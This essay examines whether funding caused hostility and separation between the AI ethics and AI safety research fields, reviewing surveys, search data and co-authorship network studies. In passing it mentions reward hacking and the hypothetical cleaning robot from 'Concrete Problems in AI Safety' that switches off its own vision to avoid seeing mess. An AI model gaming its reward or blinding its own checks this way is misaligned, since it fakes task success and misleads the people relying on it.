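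ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, then made AI an ordinary political issue. Disputes about which risks deserved attention had mostly affected research grants and newspaper columns. In 2023 they could affect laws, and most of that year's complaints were about regulation or the public's attention. The scandal and ChatGPT were less than a month apart, so nobody can separate their effects with confidence. But Aaronson's remark is evidence of plenty of hostility before ChatGPT, and MIT Technology Review's article is evidence that complaints about the money began before the scandal. Both events seem to have enlarged an existing quarrel.

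### Who wanted whom to be quiet?

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected to find each side accusing the other of stealing attention. He found instead that calls for the other field to step back came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". The safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about AI ethics work. They are frustrated when people in AI ethics insist that talk of existential risk is harmful and should stop.

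His counterexamples from the safety side are fairly mild. One is a sarcastic tweet about AI ethics that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted in December 2020. Another is Hinton's remark that the threat from superintelligence is more serious than bias and discrimination. Hinton immediately added that these problems "need to be confronted urgently", and Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of leaving that out when they quoted him.

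He has worked a little in AI ethics, mostly through teaching and committees, but says his "true heart" is on the safety side. He did not count statements systematically. As a mathematician who knows many safety researchers, he is likely to hear about attacks on them, but may miss a dismissive comment that an AI ethics researcher would remember.

Even so, the imbalance he describes is probably real, because most of the famous attacks since 2016 have come from AI ethics and been aimed at AI safety. Press coverage could explain this without people in AI ethics being more quarrelsome. In 2023 newspapers ran many warnings about extinction, and researchers whose field gets the headlines have little reason to ask the other field to be quiet. If prime ministers had been holding summits on biased hiring software instead, safety researchers might well have written the angry articles.

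Häggström thinks perceived competition for attention and resources is the main source of the conflict. More speculatively, he suggests that many people in AI ethics see society as a struggle between privileged and marginalised groups, which leaves little room for a danger that would kill everyone equally. He also suggests that longtermist arguments put people off. He accepts those arguments but no longer likes to use them in public, because people who fear that AI could kill them within a few years hardly need to think about the distant future. If he is right, safety researchers could reduce some of the hostility by changing how they argue, regardless of who funds them.

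### Does AI safety take resources from AI ethics?

The complaint would be correct if foundations set aside a fixed sum for the effects of AI on society, because every dollar for safety would then mean a dollar less for fairness research. Häggström points out that the sum need not be fixed. Headlines about extinction might persuade a foundation to spend money on AI for the first time, and some of it could go to AI ethics. Omidyar Network's $30 million from December 2023, which the firm meant to put immediate risks ahead of existential ones, looks like an example.

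EA grants could directly take money from AI ethics only if the donors would otherwise have given it to that field. Karnofsky's 2016 criteria make that unlikely, since he wanted to work on risks that could be catastrophic for the whole world. If the donors hadn't funded AI safety, they might have funded pandemic research or more malaria nets. A more plausible complaint is that EA money pays for publicity that changes what other donors and politicians care about.

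Two small studies from 2023 address the publicity part. Grunewald looked at what happened to AI ethics after existential risk became big news that spring, using evidence from policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, funding, and a comparison with environmental campaigns.

Some of the evidence on policy goes against the complaint. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the complaint better. Three of its four discussions about risk were related to existential risk, and only one was on democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, but gave it less weight than the executive order.

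For the Google searches, Grunewald took 14 topics connected with current harms, such as "algorithmic bias", Gebru's name and the AI Now Institute. Interest in 11 of them was higher after the wave of publicity than in the months between ChatGPT's release and that wave. Since ChatGPT had made people more curious about everything to do with AI, he also used a statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. The effects were small. A rise of one standard deviation (a common unit for how much a figure varies) in searches for existential risk went with these changes, also in standard deviations:

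| Search topic | Estimated change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

For the other ten topics, the model's estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Copyright is a poor measure because most searches for it have nothing to do with AI. The small negative result for "AI ethics" counts more against Grunewald's argument, though searches for the phrase still rose a great deal overall.

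Grants to a few AI ethics organisations also rose. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Grunewald also noted the ten foundations' promise of more than $200 million in November 2023.

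This evidence can't show what would have happened without the publicity. Ford might have given even more, and the rise in searches might be mostly due to ChatGPT. The search model works only if nothing besides general interest in AI affects both sets of searches, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic. Foundations also take months to approve grants, so a loss might not have appeared by the end of 2023. Grunewald chose the indicators, and he describes himself as closer to the safety side. Most importantly, he measured the effects of attention to existential risk, so his figures can't show how EA donors' grants affected AI ethics between 2016 and 2022.

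Daniel Friedrich ran a survey experiment with 82 students as a four-week project for a course on AI governance. He asked some of them about AI safety before AI bias and the others the reverse. If the two concerns compete, thinking about extinction first should make people care less about bias. Students asked about safety first did not rate bias as less important or show less support for research on it, and their support for policies against bias was somewhat higher (a coefficient of 0.23). Asking about bias first had no significant effect on views about safety.

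People who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about bias, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28. Concern about safety accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in concern about bias. If the two concerns were rivals, we would expect a negative correlation.

The positive effect on policy support could easily be due to chance. Friedrich tested three measures in two directions, and six independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The students also gave up nothing by supporting both causes, whereas a foundation with one grant left to award has to choose. The experiment counts against the idea that people have room for only one worry about AI, but it can't show how budgets respond to a year of headlines.

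Friedrich also thought the two fields wanted compatible laws. He pointed to members of the European Parliament who wrote their own version of the pause letter despite doubting its claims about existential risk, and suggested this might have sped up the EU's AI Act. One reader replied that some policies conflict. Safety analysts have sometimes wanted only a few companies to develop advanced AI, to avoid a reckless race, but that would concentrate power in the companies that people in AI ethics trust least.

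### Relations in 2025 and 2026

EA money has grown far faster since 2024 than it did before the attacks of 2022. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety roughly doubled in 2025, and it expects them to roughly triple in 2026. If hostility rose in proportion to funding, it should now be several times worse than in 2023. Recent writing from the two fields does not suggest an increase that large, though nobody seems to have counted attacks year by year.

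The quarrel hasn't ended. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wrote in March 2026 that tensions between the fields "have increasingly surfaced" in public debate and AI governance. They distinguish open confrontation from disengagement, in which the two sides ignore each other, and from the polite coexistence they see at some standards meetings. They recommend "critical bridging", in which researchers from both fields work on problems that matter to both without pretending to agree about everything. Häggström has turned his essay into a book chapter, *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), and still thinks the conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. He wants the two fields to unite against people who would develop AI as fast as possible.

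Some critics of existential risk now write more calmly. Swoboda and colleagues examine the case against worrying about it as they would any other philosophical argument, and observe that the sceptics' views have had wide media coverage but little rigorous study. In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch, which has cited Open Philanthropy's grants as a sign of where resources go, published a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) reject "longtermist abstractions" and criticise both people who hail AI as a saviour and those who call it an existential threat. They also write that their organisation takes the long-term risks of highly powerful AI seriously, and their main complaint about "superintelligence" is that these extreme positions lead to bad analysis and weaker governance.

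## Did researchers separate after the money arrived?

Nobody has shown that researchers in the two fields stopped working together after the grants began, because nobody has measured how much they worked together before. The famous attacks are weak evidence, since most researchers never wrote one. Co-authorship records are better evidence, but the main study of them only covers 2020 onward. It finds two groups whose members mostly write papers within their own group. The little evidence from before 2020 suggests that the groups were already distinct in 2016, and on good terms.

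### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general and five cover language technology. The other three are FAccT, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The sorting had three steps:

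- A keyword search kept papers that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. "Reward hacking" is a safety term, for example, and "predictive policing" is an ethics term.
- A language model read the titles and abstracts of these papers and threw out those mainly about something else, which left 6,442.
- Each paper received a score, the share of its keywords that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety keywords counts as "pure" safety, one with only ethics keywords counts as pure ethics, and the rest are mixed.

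The collection had 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers, and only 609 mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564.

Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of links that join two authors from the same field. Suppose a small network has 20 links. Nine join two safety authors, seven join two ethics authors, and four join a safety author to an ethics author. Sixteen of the 20 links stay within a field, so homophily is 80 percent.

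The figure is lower for each field on its own, because the four links between the fields are counted in both fields' figures but only once in the total. Of the 13 links that involve a safety author, nine (69 percent) are with another safety author. For ethics authors, it is seven out of 11 (64 percent).

In the real network, homophily was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. These figures imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the fields. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would have crossed, so collaboration between the fields was roughly a third as common as chance would produce.

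### Checks against chance

Roytburg and Miller compared their network with two kinds of random network. One kept every link but assigned the field labels at random. The other kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to. Neither kind came close to producing as much homophily as the real network, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The study's other headline result is weaker. According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors account for 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety authors and ethics authors. With random labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific people provide most of the connections in most networks of this kind, so the result reveals little that is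 specific to AI ethics and AI safety.

The distances between authors are also less clear-cut than they first appear:

| Pair of authors | Connected within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| One safety, one ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |
| Two ethics authors | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |

If the labels were assigned at random, 21.5 percent of safety–ethics pairs would have been within five steps of each other. The actual figure was 16.9 percent, which suggests some separation. But two ethics authors were even less likely to be that close. AI ethics seems to be a loosely connected field, so ethics authors may be far from safety authors partly because they are far from nearly everyone.

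### Does the sorting create some of the gap?

Authors were labeled the same way as papers, based on all their work in the collection. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, all of whom had published repeatedly, 51 percent were mixed, meaning they had used terms from both lists. That is hard to reconcile with two sealed communities, although a single stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed.

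The rule also counts a joint paper towards the labels of everyone who wrote it, so when a pure safety author writes with a pure ethics author, at least one of them becomes a mixed author. Taken literally, this means that two pure authors from different fields can never have a link. The 17 crossing links in every 100 must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation apparently assigned to one side or the other. Writing together makes two people's labels more alike, which produces some homophily by itself. Shuffling the labels at random does not correct for this, because it breaks the connection between people's labels and their joint papers.

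The keyword lists may distort the picture further. "Explainability" is on the safety list, although researchers in AI ethics have long wanted explanations when a program turns somebody down. "AI regulation" is on the ethics list, so a paper about laws to prevent a catastrophe could count as ethics. Two people checked 120 of the language model's decisions about which papers belonged in the collection and agreed with it more than 90 percent of the time, but that check didn't cover whether the keywords put each paper in the right field.

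A second network, which links papers that share an author, looks less divided. Its overall homophily was 71.2 percent, but only 46.5 percent of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a small number of people who write for both fields.

The study's biggest limitation as a test of the funding explanation is that it starts in 2020, when both fields had already had substantial money of their own for about three years. It also combines all six years in one network, so it cannot show whether the separation was growing. Roytburg and Miller's yearly counts in the published version rise from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, and nearly half of the collection dates from 2024 or 2025, so the result mostly reflects recent years.

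### What the papers say about the other field

A revised version of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison goes back two years further and covers 3,555 papers, including every paper from FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society since 2018. A language model scored each paper on how directly it discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The researchers themselves checked 272 of the papers.

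They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as "disengagement", though in most cases the other field's concerns probably just did not come up. Someone who has found a safer way to train a robot has no particular reason to discuss racial bias. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright, 26 from AI ethics and six from AI safety. This matches Häggström's impression that AI ethics does most of the attacking. The small total also suggests that the quarrel takes up very little of what either field publishes.

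Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to compare the meaning of titles and abstracts year by year. The two fields became more alike, mainly because safety papers moved closer to ethics papers. EA grants grew enormously over the same period, so if the money had been pulling the fields apart, we might expect the papers to have become less alike. But the papers might look more alike partly because both fields now study the same chatbots, and the researchers warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound the same. They did not examine funding, though they think it could be one of the main causes of the harshest criticism.

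### Before 2020

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) come closest to providing a count for the earlier period. For *AI safety*, they searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019. They treated AI ethics as one of three branches of AI safety and put fairness in another branch, technical safety, along with reward hacking. So as late as January 2020, some researchers still saw these topics as parts of one field.

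According to Juric and colleagues' figures, AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and much faster since 2010, well before Open Philanthropy's first AI grant. Research activity as a whole increased significantly from 2015, but there were still few papers on reward hacking and other problems associated with the long term. However, Juric and colleagues did not look at who wrote with whom, and their databases miss much AI safety research, partly because some organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had decided not to publish most of their work.

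Karnofsky's three advisers wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) with three other researchers two months before Open Philanthropy's first large AI grant. One of the other researchers, Paul Christiano, had support from a 2015 Future of Life Institute grant.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, and uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or switch off its own vision to avoid seeing any mess. The paper supports work on fairness but sets it aside as a different problem, citing both the 2008 paper from Pisa and "Fairness Through Awareness". It also describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute as part of a separate "futurist community", so its authors did not see themselves as belonging to one of two camps.

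One experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed shows where AI safety and AI ethics could overlap. Speech recognition programs do badly on accented speech and are usually too confident in their wrong transcriptions. The experiment was to build a program that detects when its transcriptions are uncertain. A fairness researcher could have worked on the same program and studied whose speech it kept transcribing incorrectly.

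These researchers already treated fairness as other people's work before the large grants, so their paper is evidence against the idea that later grants split a single community. It cannot show how often they collaborated with fairness researchers.

### People and papers that crossed over

From 2018, researchers in both fields could publish at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which two professional societies for AI and computing run jointly. Some of its papers deal with problems from the safety agenda. One from 2018, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, is about the side effects of machines that pursue rewards too greedily, a problem much like the one in the example of the robot and the vase.

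Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their paper there in February 2020. Carina Prunkl worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy supported, so EA funding did not keep the institute's researchers away from AI ethics conferences. The two researchers charted several institutes by how advanced the AI they study is and how far ahead they look. AI Now is in the corner for the immediate effects of current systems, and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI is mostly at the top, for long-term effects. They placed their own research in between, on the long-term effects of fairly ordinary AI, and argued that talk of two camps had led people to neglect it.

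A larger collaboration followed in 2021. "Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models" has 23 authors, including Abeba Birhane, a prominent AI ethics researcher, and Geoffrey Irving, a leading safety researcher whose new organisation is now funded by Coefficient Giving. The first risk it lists is discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their categories of AI ethics risks from this paper, so their study defines AI ethics by a list that Irving helped to write.

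Work has also moved from AI ethics towards safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes three of the five problems from the 2016 paper and matches each with a real case to examine what the original way of thinking leaves out. It criticizes the safety agenda while engaging with it seriously.

These examples show that crossing over was possible, but they don't show that it was common. In January 2021, Stix and Maas (2021) described a "fuzzy split" in *Bridging the Gap* between people concerned with the near term and people concerned with the long term. They suggested that the two groups tolerate different amounts of uncertainty, accept different kinds of evidence, and disagree about whether policies made today will still matter when AI is much more advanced. They also warned that a perceived division can become real if enough people act on it. They did not mention competition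 for grants. A critic might say that Matthijs Maas had little reason to raise the subject, because he worked at the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded.

### What researchers say keeps them apart

For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two fields together. They mainly wanted to know why researchers concerned with the harms of AI so rarely study people, for example through interviews or experiments.

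Technical researchers valued such studies less than researchers on the social side of AI did, and collaborated across disciplines less than the other groups. But hardly anyone described a disagreement about goals. One philosopher said that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same", and that the difficulty was finding the right people to work with. Supervisors could be an obstacle too. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn" social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research to a supervisor who cared mostly about benchmarks.

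A governance researcher said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence". One interviewee thought a computational paper cost less than $1,000, while another had to give up a $300,000 study with human participants. A donor who wants many results for a given sum will therefore tend to fund technical work, and could keep the fields apart without meaning to. Bo and colleagues add that grant programmes themed around "alignment" discourage other proposals before anyone writes them. Their two examples come from OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, so this effect is not limited to EA donors.

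Both sides saw lack of funding as a barrier to research with people. Respondents rated it 2.3 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, just behind lack of time at 2.6, and the disciplines did not differ significantly. The sample probably makes relations look better than they are, since people who dislike the other field have little reason to attend a conference about uniting the two. The survey also compares disciplines, which only partly match the division between AI ethics and AI safety.

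### The missing test

A proper test would extend Roytburg and Miller's network to cover 2010 to 2019 and add the date of each author's first grant. The bibliographies they used include those years, so the conference papers would be easy to collect. The test would also need preprints and institutes' own reports, because much early safety research was never presented at a conference. It should label authors only by what they had written before each collaboration, so that a joint paper could not change its own authors' labels.

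The main test would compare grant recipients' co-authors before and after the grants. Suppose the share of co-authors from the other field fell from 10 percent before the grant to 4 percent in the five years after it. If the share fell from 10 to 6 percent among similar researchers who received nothing, the grants would account for only about two of the six percentage points.

The hard part would be finding similar researchers. The roughly 260 applicants whom the Future of Life Institute turned down in 2015 would be ideal, since they had wanted money for the same kind of work, but their names are confidential. Grants to institutes would also complicate the test, because they pay for students and staff who do not appear in any donor's database. The test should include grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and the other ethics donors, since they also paid for separate institutions.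 So few people published on AI safety before 2015 that a handful of collaborations could change the result.

The funding explanation lacks evidence that the network had many links between the fields in 2014 and that those links disappeared first among people with EA grants. If the network had hardly any links between the fields in 2014, there was no single community for EA money to divide.
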